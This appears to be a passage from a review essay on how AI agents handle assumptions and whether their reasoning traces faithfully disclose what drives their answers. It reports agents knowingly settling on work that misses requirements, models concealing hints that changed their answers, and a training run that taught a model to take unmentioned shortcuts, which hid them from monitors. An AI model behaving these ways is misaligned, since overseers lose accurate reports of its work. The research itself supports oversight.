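Agents that have finished a long job can usually say what happened if someone asks. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents 4,799 questions about the state of the work on 37 coding tasks. The agents answered 93.6 percent correctly. Readers with the full record of the work answered 92.7 percent correctly, but readers with only the agents' reports answered 52.0 percent correctly. The most common problem was that a report mentioned something without enough detail. The questions covered much more than assumptions, but a guess about a database's structure could easily get lost in the same way.

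Some of this gap is unavoidable because reports have to leave most things out. When Xu and colleagues had a model with access to the full record rewrite the reports without making them longer, readers recovered about eight percentage points more. Asking the agent works much better, but an engineer has to know there is something to ask about.

Asking a general question may not be enough when the agent has already concluded that its choice is fine. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) studies cases in which an agent considers a solution that meets a requirement but chooses one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. The instructions in these cases are complete, but the agent adds its own premise, such as "this situation will never arise" or "a weaker version will do".

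In one example, an agent had to write a function that repairs the failed fields of a record while preserving the fields that were already correct. The agent first considered applying new data only to the failed fields, but then chose to merge all the new data into the record, which could overwrite correct fields. It went ahead with the merge despite writing in its trace that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests.

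To bring out such choices, Wang and Zhang sent the agent a message before it wrote any code. They posed as the maintainers of the task description and asked where a requirement could be handled differently. GPT-5.6-Luna reported 90 such choices in 61 of 113 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash reported 227 in 105 tasks. In a further message, the researchers asked the agent to check each choice against the original description. They counted what the agents reported, not what the finished code did, so some of these choices may have been harmless, or the question itself may have prompted them.

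How the agent is asked seems to matter. With the advisor role, GPT-5.6-Luna passed 49.6 percent of the tasks in the first run. When the researchers dropped the role and asked directly whether the agent had departed from a requirement, the model passed 43.4 percent, the same as with no question. Wang and Zhang suggest that a developer who has accepted a choice sees nothing to report, while an advisor has a reason to mention it. The difference is only seven tasks in a single run, and pass rates varied by about three percentage points between runs, so the advantage of the advisor role needs a larger test.

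## What happens to conclusions when an assumption is withdrawn

An agent can mark an assumption correctly and still rely on it after it is withdrawn. Suppose the migration agent writes, "Assuming last night's backup finished, we can delete the old columns." An engineer then tells it to disregard the message that led it to assume this. If the agent deletes the columns anyway, marking the assumption did not stop it from acting on it. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether models drop the conclusions they drew from an assumption once it is withdrawn.

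The test also has to keep withdrawal apart from denial:

- Withdrawal: "Ignore my message that the backup finished." The backup may or may not have finished.
- Denial: "The backup did not finish." The shop has no complete backup from last night.

When an assumption is withdrawn, the agent has to check whether anything else supports the conclusions that relied on it. Doyle's truth maintenance system does this automatically. A language model has to do it while the withdrawn assumption is still in the conversation.

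A fair test needs some cases where the answer should change and others where it should stay the same. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by always changing its answer, or by never changing it.

### An early test that added premises

*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of this kind, Belief-R. In one example, the model is told that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It should conclude that she will study late. The test then adds one of two premises. One is that she will study late there if the library stays open. This should make the model unsure, because the library might close. The other is that she will study late there if she has textbooks to read. This only adds another possible reason to study late, so the model should keep its conclusion.

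The researchers tested about 30 models, and those that were better at updating their conclusions when they should were usually worse at keeping them when they shouldn't change. The best model averaged only about 50 percent across the two kinds of case, the same score a model could get by always keeping its first conclusion or always becoming unsure. Asking the models to reason step by step hardly helped.

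The right answers in Belief-R depend on common sense, and the dataset includes only questions on which at least four of five annotators agreed. In classical logic, a new premise never cancels a conclusion, so it still follows that the student will study late, regardless of the third premise. Because the question is about what "necessarily had to follow", a model that answered it literally would be marked wrong for a valid deduction. Later studies avoid this problem by removing premises, which can leave a conclusion unsupported even in classical logic.

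### Right answers dropped along with their support

In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested what models do when a conclusion loses one reason but may still have another. In their simplest task, a model chooses between three candidates. A candidate with priority wins, and if nobody has priority, the highest score wins. If B has priority and the scores are 7 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C, the model should choose B. The researchers then withdraw "B has priority" and ask again. The answer should still be B, but now because B has the highest score. In the other version, A has 9 and B has 7, so the withdrawal should change the answer from B to A.

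The other three tasks adapt existing tests. In bAbI, the model reads reports of people's movements and works out where a person is. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it uses given facts and rules to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters were tested, including versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. After the withdrawal, each model answered either directly or after writing a short reason. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

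| Task | First answer | Should stay, direct | Should stay, with reason | Should change, direct | Should change, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

The candidate task gives the clearest result because the models almost always got the first answer right. When they answered directly, they abandoned the right candidate more than half the time. Many seem to have ruled out the candidate when only its priority was withdrawn. A model that does this and picks the better of the other two will always be right when the answer should change and always wrong when it should stay. OLMo-3-7B nearly matched this pattern, answering correctly 98.9 percent of the time when the answer should change and 0.2 percent when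 it should stay.

Some of the written reasons contain the same mistake. In one case, candidate S lost its priority but still had the highest score, 837. Gemma 3 27B chose candidate X instead, which it described as having "the highest score at 774".

Having the model write a reason usually helped, but the effect varied widely. When the answer should stay the same, Qwen3-14B improved from 17.1 to 97.5 percent, but Mistral-7B only from 5.4 to 9.0 percent. Gemma 3 4B became much better at keeping its answer (61.7 to 97.5 percent) but worse at changing it (55.8 to 43.2 percent).

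When a withdrawal changes the right answer on FOLIO, the new answer is always "Unknown". A model that said "Unknown" after every withdrawal would get all of these cases right and all the others wrong, and the direct answers tend strongly toward this pattern. The low scores on FOLIO and ProofWriter also come partly from trouble with the logic itself, since the models often got the first question wrong and Park and colleagues scored the second answer regardless.

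When the answer in bAbI should change, the model has to return to an earlier conclusion. If Mary moved to the kitchen and then to the garden, and the second report is withdrawn, the model should again conclude that she is in the kitchen. bAbI was the only task on which direct answers were worse when the answer should change than when it should stay the same. When the models wrote a reason, they did equally well in both cases.

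Models can also treat a withdrawal as a denial. In one ProofWriter example, Qwen3-32B wrote that "the statement cannot be derived" from what remained, but answered "False" instead of "Unknown". Park and colleagues picked this example and the one about candidate S because many models failed them, so neither shows how common these mistakes are.

The researchers instructed five models to judge from the remaining evidence and to keep their previous answer if that evidence still supported it. This raised direct accuracy by an average of only 3.2 percentage points in cases where the answer should stay the same. Fine-tuning the models on each task raised it by 31.5 to 53.2 points. However, models trained only on the candidate task improved by just 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other three, so they may have mostly learned that task's pattern.

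Park and colleagues tested fairly small models, with reasons much shorter than the traces that reasoning models write. Even these short reasons helped a lot, so a long trace might remove more of the errors, but we can't tell from this study.

### Wrong answers that persist

In other experiments, models fail in the opposite way and keep a conclusion they no longer have grounds for. In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) gave models logic problems, then made one small change to the premises, such as adding or removing a fact, and asked the question again. Dhanda defines inertia as the share of cases in which a model's first answer was right and should have changed but didn't. Inertia was 60 percent for both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and 20 percent for Phi-4-mini. Qwen3-1.7B was always right when a new premise supported the statement in question, but always wrong when the change removed support or added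 a fact that defeated the conclusion.

The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "Uncertain" after every change. It was therefore right whenever the test removed a premise, because the correct answer after a removal is always "Uncertain". This means the test can't detect the overcorrection that Park and colleagues found. The test is also small, with 20 or 30 problems per model.

Both studies tested Qwen3-4B. Dhanda found that it never gave the right answer in ProofWriter after a supporting premise was removed. In Park and colleagues' direct-answer test, it was right in 15.4 percent of the ProofWriter cases where the answer should change, but in 91.0 percent of those in FOLIO. How well the model revises its conclusions evidently depends on the task, so it makes little sense to say that it generally revises too little or too much.

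Inertia also appears in longer conversations. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "contextual inertia" for a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning even when new information has made part of it invalid. In one of their set-ups, a user poses a maths problem with wrong values and corrects them one at a time. In another, the user reveals the conditions gradually.

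Chen and colleagues looked for the source of the errors in problems that a model could usually solve when it had all the information at once. They had GPT-4o examine conversations in which the model got the final answer wrong. GPT-4o traced 70 to 90 percent of these errors to the model's earlier responses, and the rest to new mistakes in the last turn. The final answers also closely resembled the responses just before them, about equally whether they were right or wrong. The models seem to have reused their earlier work without checking whether it still applied.

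Agents can do something similar with their actions. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that agents in a maze experiment treated the earlier moves in their context as examples to imitate, even when those moves were bad.

A correction sometimes requires a model to reconsider possibilities it had ruled out. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which a hidden rule accepts some sets of three numbers and rejects others. After each piece of evidence, the model lists the rules that are still possible. In a short example, the three candidate rules are that the numbers go up, that their sum is more than 10, and that the largest and smallest differ by at most 5.

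| Evidence | Rules still possible |
|---|---|
| The rule accepts (4, 5, 6) | Going up; sum; difference |
| The rule rejects (3, 8, 1) | Going up; difference |
| Correction: the rule accepts (3, 8, 1) | Sum |

After the correction, the model has to bring back the sum rule and drop the other two. Qwen3.5-9B failed 60.0 percent of these tests, meaning it got at least one of three attempts wrong. It also failed 47.0 percent of tests in which new evidence was redundant and the list should have stayed the same. The models were more likely to fail when the correction came long after the mistake. In the models' rankings of all the candidates, those that the correction should have restored often remained near the bottom.

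Detailed instructions for tracking the evidence increased Qwen3.5-9B's failure rate on corrections from 60.0 to 69.0 percent. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate lists reduced it to 8.0 percent. A version trained only on a different task, diagnosing faults in circuits, failed 34.0 percent of the time, so part of the skill carried over. In a pilot study with larger models, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus made errors on 20.0 to 46.7 percent of 135 examples. Those examples also contained irrelevant remarks, so the errors may have had little to do with corrections.

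Chen and colleagues also reduced inertia through training. They rewarded a model for correct final answers and for responses it would have been likely to give if it had seen the whole corrected problem at once. This raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the corrected maths problems from 81.4 to 89.8 percent.

How much a model has written before the withdrawal may help explain why some studies find overcorrection and others find inertia. Park and colleagues' models had usually written only a word or a letter, and the withdrawal quoted the exact claim to disregard. Chen and colleagues' models had often written a full solution that they could copy. Researchers could test this explanation by withdrawing the same premise after a one-word answer and after a page of working. If the explanation is right, inertia is a greater danger than overcorrection for an agent that has built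 a long plan on an assumption.

### Suppositions that the model has to close itself

In the experiments on withdrawal and correction, the researchers supply the premise and tell the model that it no longer holds. A model that makes its own assumption has to detect where that assumption stops applying without being told. Logic puzzles and formal proofs can test this ability.

*Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024) uses puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one puzzle, Greeny says that Pinky is a knave, Bluey says "I am a knight", and Pinky says that Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a knave. If we assume that Pinky is telling the truth, then Greeny is a knight, so Greeny's statement is true and Pinky is a knave, which contradicts the assumption. Pinky must therefore be a knave, which makes Greeny's statement true and Greeny a knight.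 Since Pinky's statement is false and its first half is true, the second half must be false, so Bluey is a knight.

The models in this study predate the first reasoning models, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The strongest, Llama 3 70B, solved 29 percent of the simplest three-character puzzles, compared with 13 percent for guessing. With eight worked examples in the prompt, it solved 60 percent of these but only 20 percent of six-character puzzles. It had particular trouble working out what follows if a statement is false. The scores count only final answers, so they don't measure whether a model kept its suppositions separate.

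In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 models write proofs in a small language for natural deduction. Curly braces mark the scope of each supposition, much as Jaśkowski's boxes do. At each step, a proof checker maintains an "assumption base" of the premises, the suppositions still open and any results still in scope. It rejects a step that uses a formula outside this base.

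GPT-5 made such an error when it had to derive "A and C" from four premises. To get A, it started from the fact that either C is false or A is true, and tried to show that A holds in both cases. Here is a simplified version of its argument.

| Line | Formula | GPT-5's reason | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬C ∨ A | Follows from a premise | Yes |
| 2 | ¬C | Supposed, to open case 1 | Yes |
| 3 | A | Claimed inside case 1 | No |
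| 4 | A | Supposed, to open case 2 | Yes |
| 5 | A | Holds in both cases | No, because line 3 failed |

GPT-5 can use A in case 2, which assumes it, but nothing in case 1 establishes A, so line 3 asserts what the model was trying to prove.

A does follow from the premises, but by a different route. If A were false, line 1 would make C false, and the premise B → A would make B false too. B and C would then have the same truth value, which by another premise would make C true. C cannot be both true and false, so A must be true. A test that checked only whether GPT-5 had reached a true conclusion would have missed its mistake.

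Newer models do much better at writing these proofs. The table shows the percentage of 400 fairly simple proofs that passed a strict checker and a lenient one. The lenient checker allows slips such as a missing bracket or confusing the left and right halves of "A and B", but still rejects serious logical errors.

| Model | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 15 |
| o3 | 53 | 80 |
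| GPT-5 | 62 | 92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 99 |

The best models therefore rarely break the rules of scope in short proofs. But three-quarters of the problems involve no more than three basic statements, and the notation requires the model to open and close every supposition explicitly. Ordinary prose doesn't require this, so an agent that writes flawless proofs could still forget that a statement in its notes was only a supposition. The study also doesn't report how many errors came from using a result after its supposition had closed, because it counts these together with formulas that the model never derived.

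Models sometimes flag a step as invalid but include it anyway. In one proof, Mistral's Magistral used C to derive a contradiction and added the comment "But C is not directly available here". It then tried other approaches but left the faulty step in the proof.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often reject inferences from their own proofs when they see them in isolation. An agent's designer could therefore have the model judge each important claim again in a fresh context that contains only the claim and its support set.

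## Tests that alter the prompt or the trace and watch the answer

A support set is useful only if the claims in it led to the conclusion. The migration agent might write that it will go ahead because the column lists match, when it would have gone ahead anyway because an engineer said the job was urgent. An experimenter can't tell this from reading the trace, but can change one thing in the prompt or the trace and see whether the decision changes. Some tests add a hint to the prompt and, if the hint changes the answer, check whether the model mentions it. Others cut, corrupt or resample steps of the trace and check whether the answer changes.

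### Hints that change the answer

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. They biased the prompt, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by arranging the worked examples so that the positions of their answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted toward the bias, but their written reasoning rarely mentioned it.

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space.

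Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and Young counted the cases where a model switched to that answer after seeing the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace treated the hint as a reason for the answer.

| Hint | What the prompt contains | Switched answers | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
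| Sycophancy | The opinion of a Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | An answer key inside a formatted tag | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The answer that an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical | An answer from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7 percent, ranging from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference.

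The consistency hint matters most for agents because it resembles an agent rereading its own notes. If the migration agent finds "structures match" in a file it wrote last week, it may adopt the claim without mentioning the file.

However, the hint may not have caused all of the switches, since a model can change its answer merely because the prompt has changed. A sixth hint, which only reordered the options so that the target came first, produced 186 switches. If the consistency hint produced as many by chance, and none of those traces mentioned it, the models acknowledged the hint in about half of the remaining 464 cases.

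DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 percent of the hints in Young's test, almost twice the rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

All these hints were misleading, whereas an agent's assumptions are often right. Young describes Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. If that pattern holds more widely, models may be least likely to mention the assumptions that usually help them, such as the assumption that test systems resemble live ones.

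### What the answer leaves out

A model can mention a hint in its trace and leave it out of the answer the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched both texts for hint-related keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had followed the hint.

| Where the keywords appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
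| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The models differed widely in how often they left the keywords out of their answers. GPT-OSS-120B used the keywords in 93.0 percent of its traces and in none of its 819 answers, while Qwen3.5-27B left them out of the answer in only 19.6 percent of cases. Models often told the user about the professor's opinion, but in 62.7 percent of the cases with a leaked answer key, the keywords appeared only in the trace.

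Relying on keywords may overstate the share of cases where only the trace mentioned the hint, because a trace of several thousand words could easily contain keywords such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation" for other reasons. Also, nobody had asked the models to list their influences in the answer. Even so, an engineer who receives only the migration agent's final report should not expect it to include every premise in the trace.

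### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the trace instead of the prompt. Their main model had 175 billion parameters and predated reasoning models, so its traces averaged only four sentences.

In one test, researchers cut the trace after each sentence and made the model answer at once. In another, they replaced a sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model had to find the share of the whole population that has at least four, which is 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed 24 percent to 20 percent in the trace, the model evidently used the altered sentence, because it calculated 6 percent. That wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67 percent.

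The table shows four of the researchers' eight tasks. The scores in the last two columns range from 0, meaning the answer never changed wherever they intervened, to 1, meaning it always changed.

| Task | Accuracy without and with a trace | Effect of cutting | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% → 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic exam questions (LogiQA) | 42% → 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
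| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 59% → 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% → 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The trace had almost no effect on the answers to easy science questions. It changed many answers to the logic questions but did not make them more accurate.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the trace with rows of dots, to test whether the trace helped only by giving the model more time to compute. The dots didn't improve accuracy. Rewording the trace made little difference, which suggests that the model wasn't storing useful information in its choice of words.

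On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest model did. This difference may reflect ability as much as faithfulness. A model that can answer correctly without a trace is unlikely to change its answer after writing one, however accurately the trace describes its reasoning. The title of a later re-examination, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, suggests the same possibility.

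An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret because a model may notice the mistake and repair it. Kou and colleagues' OLMo-3 model, for example, often wrote "wait" soon after an inserted error. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by deleting everything after the corrupted step, so the model has no later steps in which to repair the mistake.

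### Resampling one sentence at a time

Making a model answer immediately can hide a sentence's effect on the reasoning that would have followed. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore let the model finish. They have it continue 100 times from just after a sentence and 100 times from just before it, so that it can write something else in that place. They then compare the final answers, using only the replacements that differ clearly in meaning from the original:

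importance = Σ q(a) ln(q(a) / p(a))

Here p(a) is the share of runs that end in answer a with the original sentence, q(a) is the share with a different sentence, and the sum covers every answer. Suppose 80 percent of runs with the original sentence give the right answer and 20 percent give a particular wrong one, but with a different sentence the shares are 30 and 70 percent. The importance is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. It would be 0 if changing the sentence left the shares the same.

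One test problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model reasons that each of the five digits takes four bits, which leads it toward an answer of 20. This is wrong because 6 is 110 in binary, so the first digit needs only three bits. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decides to convert the number to decimal, and its chance of reaching the right answer jumps. It gets 419,430, finds that this takes 19 bits, notices the conflict with its earlier 20, checks its arithmetic and finally explains the mistake. Forcing an immediate answer after the thirteenth sentence would miss that sentence's importance, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

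Across 20 traces, sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty, including those that reconsidered an earlier step, had more influence than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. Calculations had seemed most important when the model was forced to answer. The difference makes sense because once a model has decided on a calculation, it usually gets the same result however it words the steps.

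The sample is small and consists of mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved only some of the time, and none of the sentence categories isolates assumptions. But if the pattern holds for agents, a program that shortens a trace by keeping only its firm results would remove the sentences that determined the direction of the reasoning. For example, it would remove "Maybe I should list the live columns", which establishes no result but could determine whether the agent preserves customers' last names.

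Marking a supposition can also change which steps matter. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) tested models on premises that contradict ordinary knowledge. The models' logic was more accurate when they were prompted to acknowledge the contradiction first. The most influential steps also shifted from mostly recalled facts and expressions of uncertainty to mostly plans and calculations. The paper suggests that the models had been struggling to set aside what they knew. A label such as "supposition" may therefore help the agent's own reasoning as well as its readers.

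### Starting from someone else's mistake

Agents often take over half-finished work. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) tests how much an unfinished trace influences the model that receives it. The study uses five open-weight models and two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

Initial tests confirmed that the content of a trace matters. A model's own full trace raised its accuracy by 18.1 to 33.1 percentage points over answering without one. Random text of the same length changed accuracy by −3.9 to +4.2 points, and a trace from a different question changed it by −18.4 to +3.0 points. When the words of the original trace were shuffled, the gain was at most 10.8 points.

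They then took fragments that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave them to another, usually stronger, model. The ranges in the table cover the different pairs of models.

| Test and share of trace | Repeats the wrong answer at once | Repeats it after more reasoning | Right after more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, 20% | 27.5–50.7% | 15.3–33.2% | 42.9–68.1% |
| GPQA Diamond, 80% | 50.2–66.1% | 30.1–56.8% | 25.5–50.3% |
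| MMLU-Pro, 20% | 28.3–42.2% | 14.2–23.9% | 46.4–69.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, 80% | 56.6–74.8% | 40.2–60.3% | 21.2–45.4% |

Some of these repeats would have happened anyway, because a question that misleads one model may well mislead another. The longer fragments probably also come from harder questions, since the first model had more time to find the right answer and still hadn't. The benefit of further reasoning is clearer, because the comparison uses the same fragments. An agent that inherits another's notes should therefore reason further before it acts, and it would do better still to receive the observations separately from the first agent's interpretation of them.

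Ballon and colleagues caution that their experiments don't measure faithfulness. The experiments show that the text of a trace affects the answer, but not whether something unwritten also affects it.

### Why the measured rates disagree

Researchers don't agree on what counts as acknowledging a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. A search for set phrases found an acknowledgement in 74.4 percent of them. Using a panel of three language models to judge the traces without a match raised this to 82.6 percent. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged every trace, the figure was 69.7 percent. The phrase-search figure is uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by hint type implies about 82 percent.

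The classifiers disagreed most about whether traces acknowledged the professor's opinion. The combined method found an acknowledgement in 97.3 percent of those traces, and Claude found one in 53.9 percent. In 883 cases only the combined method found one, and in two cases only Claude did. The phrase search accepts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. The phrase search would therefore count "The professor says B, but let me work it out" as an acknowledgement, while Claude might not.

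The choice of classifier can reverse a comparison between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the combined method and seventh by Claude's judgement. Young had no human labels to determine which ranking was right.

Judging individual traces is harder still. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, compared several methods on five datasets that label traces as faithful or unfaithful. With Qwen3, a language-model judge had an average balanced accuracy of about 0.58, where guessing would score 0.5. Forcing early answers, as Lanham and colleagues did, reached about 0.61. The paper's own method, which reads the model's internal states, reached 0.75.

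Anyone measuring how agents handle assumptions would face the same choice between counting mentions of an assumption and checking whether the agent presents its conclusion as depending on it. An agent that writes "assuming the structures match" and later reports "safe to migrate" would get full credit from a phrase search, even though it didn't present its conclusion as depending on the assumption.

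### Traces that are informative but incomplete

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that hint tests make traces look less useful than they are. "CoT" stands for "chain of thought", another name for a trace. METR points out that the usual hints are very easy to use. A model can read "the answer is A" and answer A without needing to work anything out in writing. Multiple-choice questions also let a model reach the target by guessing.

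METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. It also wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gives the answer as 4,002 plus the length of a piece of text, so a model usually has to do some written work to use it.

METR used a relaxed standard, under which a trace passes if it either mentions the clue or shows every major step in working it out. A trace would pass even if the model worked through the clue's arithmetic but claimed that the numbers came from a dream. In 21,272 runs where the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three traces that plausibly failed. The models did not reliably meet the strict standard, which requires them to mention the clue, even when the clues were hard.

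METR also used OpenAI's o3 to classify whether the model had used a clue, giving it the traces but not the prompts. It flagged 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2 percent of those that didn't. If only one run in 100 used a clue, about four in five flagged runs would be false positives, though that might be acceptable for deciding which runs a person should check.

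These are strong results, but METR had to use what it calls a "rather unnatural" prompt to make the models use the clues consistently, and this may have made them mention the clues more. More importantly for assumptions, the finding that traces almost never fail covers only clues that take some work to use. An agent can rely on an assumption such as "the live database has the same structure as the test one" in a single step, as a model can with "the answer is A", so it belongs with the premises that models often leave out. The detector still caught about 99 percent of the runs that used the easiest clues, but it only had to detect whether the model had used a clue, not what the clue was.

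How much this matters depends on what the trace is used for. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) challenges the practice of treating traces as explanations, which it found in 244 of 1,000 papers that used traces. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) responds that part of the apparent unfaithfulness in hint tests is incompleteness. An incomplete trace may be good enough for catching an agent that is planning sabotage, since that takes many steps, but not for compiling a support set, where one missing premise can keep a false conclusion from being withdrawn.

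### When training reaches the trace

Training can change what a model discloses without improving its behaviour. Chen, Benton and colleagues used reinforcement learning that led models to exploit hints for reward. According to Young, the models mentioned the hints in their traces less than 2 percent of the time.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published when Google released the model, describes a more recent example. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

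A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that solution features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. If the shortcuts themselves increased by the same proportion, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who monitored the run by counting the words would have thought the problem was more than half solved.

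This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A developer who wants fewer unfounded guesses could easily make the same mistake. Penalising phrases like "I'm guessing" or "assume for now" in a trace might only teach the agent to guess without saying so. It would be safer to reward the agent for actions such as checking the live columns before deleting anything, and for stating its assumptions in the final report.

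Some models may also be able to keep things out of their traces when asked. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control their written reasoning.

### Omitted premises and unused ones

A program can't label a premise that the agent never writes down. An agent may also write down a premise and label it correctly but not use it, so that withdrawing it changes nothing. A designer can look for both problems by rerunning the migration agent on a copy of the shop's systems.

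To find omitted premises, the designer changes a fact in the agent's surroundings, such as whether an engineer has called the job urgent. If the agent goes ahead when the engineer has made that remark but waits for a check when the engineer hasn't, the remark belongs in the support set of "the migration can safely start at two", whether or not the trace mentions it.

The designer can find unused premises by editing the trace. Replacing "the structures match" with "the structures differ" tests how the agent responds when the premise is denied, and replacing it with "nobody has compared the structures" tests how it responds when the premise is withdrawn. If the agent deletes the old columns in every version, the premise wasn't controlling the decision, and marking it "refuted" in the notes probably won't change the decision either.

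This conclusion may not hold when an agent has more than one reason for a claim. For example, an agent that also has the nightly program's log can rightly keep its claim about the last_name column. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with steps supported by several lines of reasoning. The designer would have to remove both reasons together, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of reasons. It makes sense to start with the few premises behind actions that the agent can't undo.

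## Tests that track the answer while the model reasons

When the migration agent writes, "Maybe the structures differ. Let me think about this again," it may have settled on starting the migration several paragraphs earlier, and the rethinking probably won't change that. An engineer reading those sentences would assume that the agent was still undecided. Editing a sentence shows how much it affects the answer, but to find out when the model settled on that answer, researchers have to measure it repeatedly as the reasoning unfolds.

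### Forced answers and probes

One way to track a model's answer as it reasons is forced answering, which means interrupting the model at many points and making it answer at once, as Lanham and colleagues did. This shows what the model would say if it had to stop there. It can make the model look more decided than it is, because a model that hasn't settled on an answer can still give one when pressed, so it helps to record how much probability the model gives its choice.

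Researchers can train a probe to predict the model's final answer from its activations (hidden states) at earlier points in the reasoning, without changing the reasoning. If the probe predicts accurately on new questions, the activations at those points already contained information about the answer.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model used this information. The probe might pick up on a word in the question that tends to go with option B, while the model reaches B in another way. To show that the model used the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes too, as Du and Hu did with impossible questions.

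### Recall questions and hard science questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used both methods on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read each trace up to a given point and predict which option the reasoning model would choose. They told Gemini not to solve the question itself, and to answer "N/A" if the text didn't yet lean toward any option. All three methods are meant to predict the reasoning model's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

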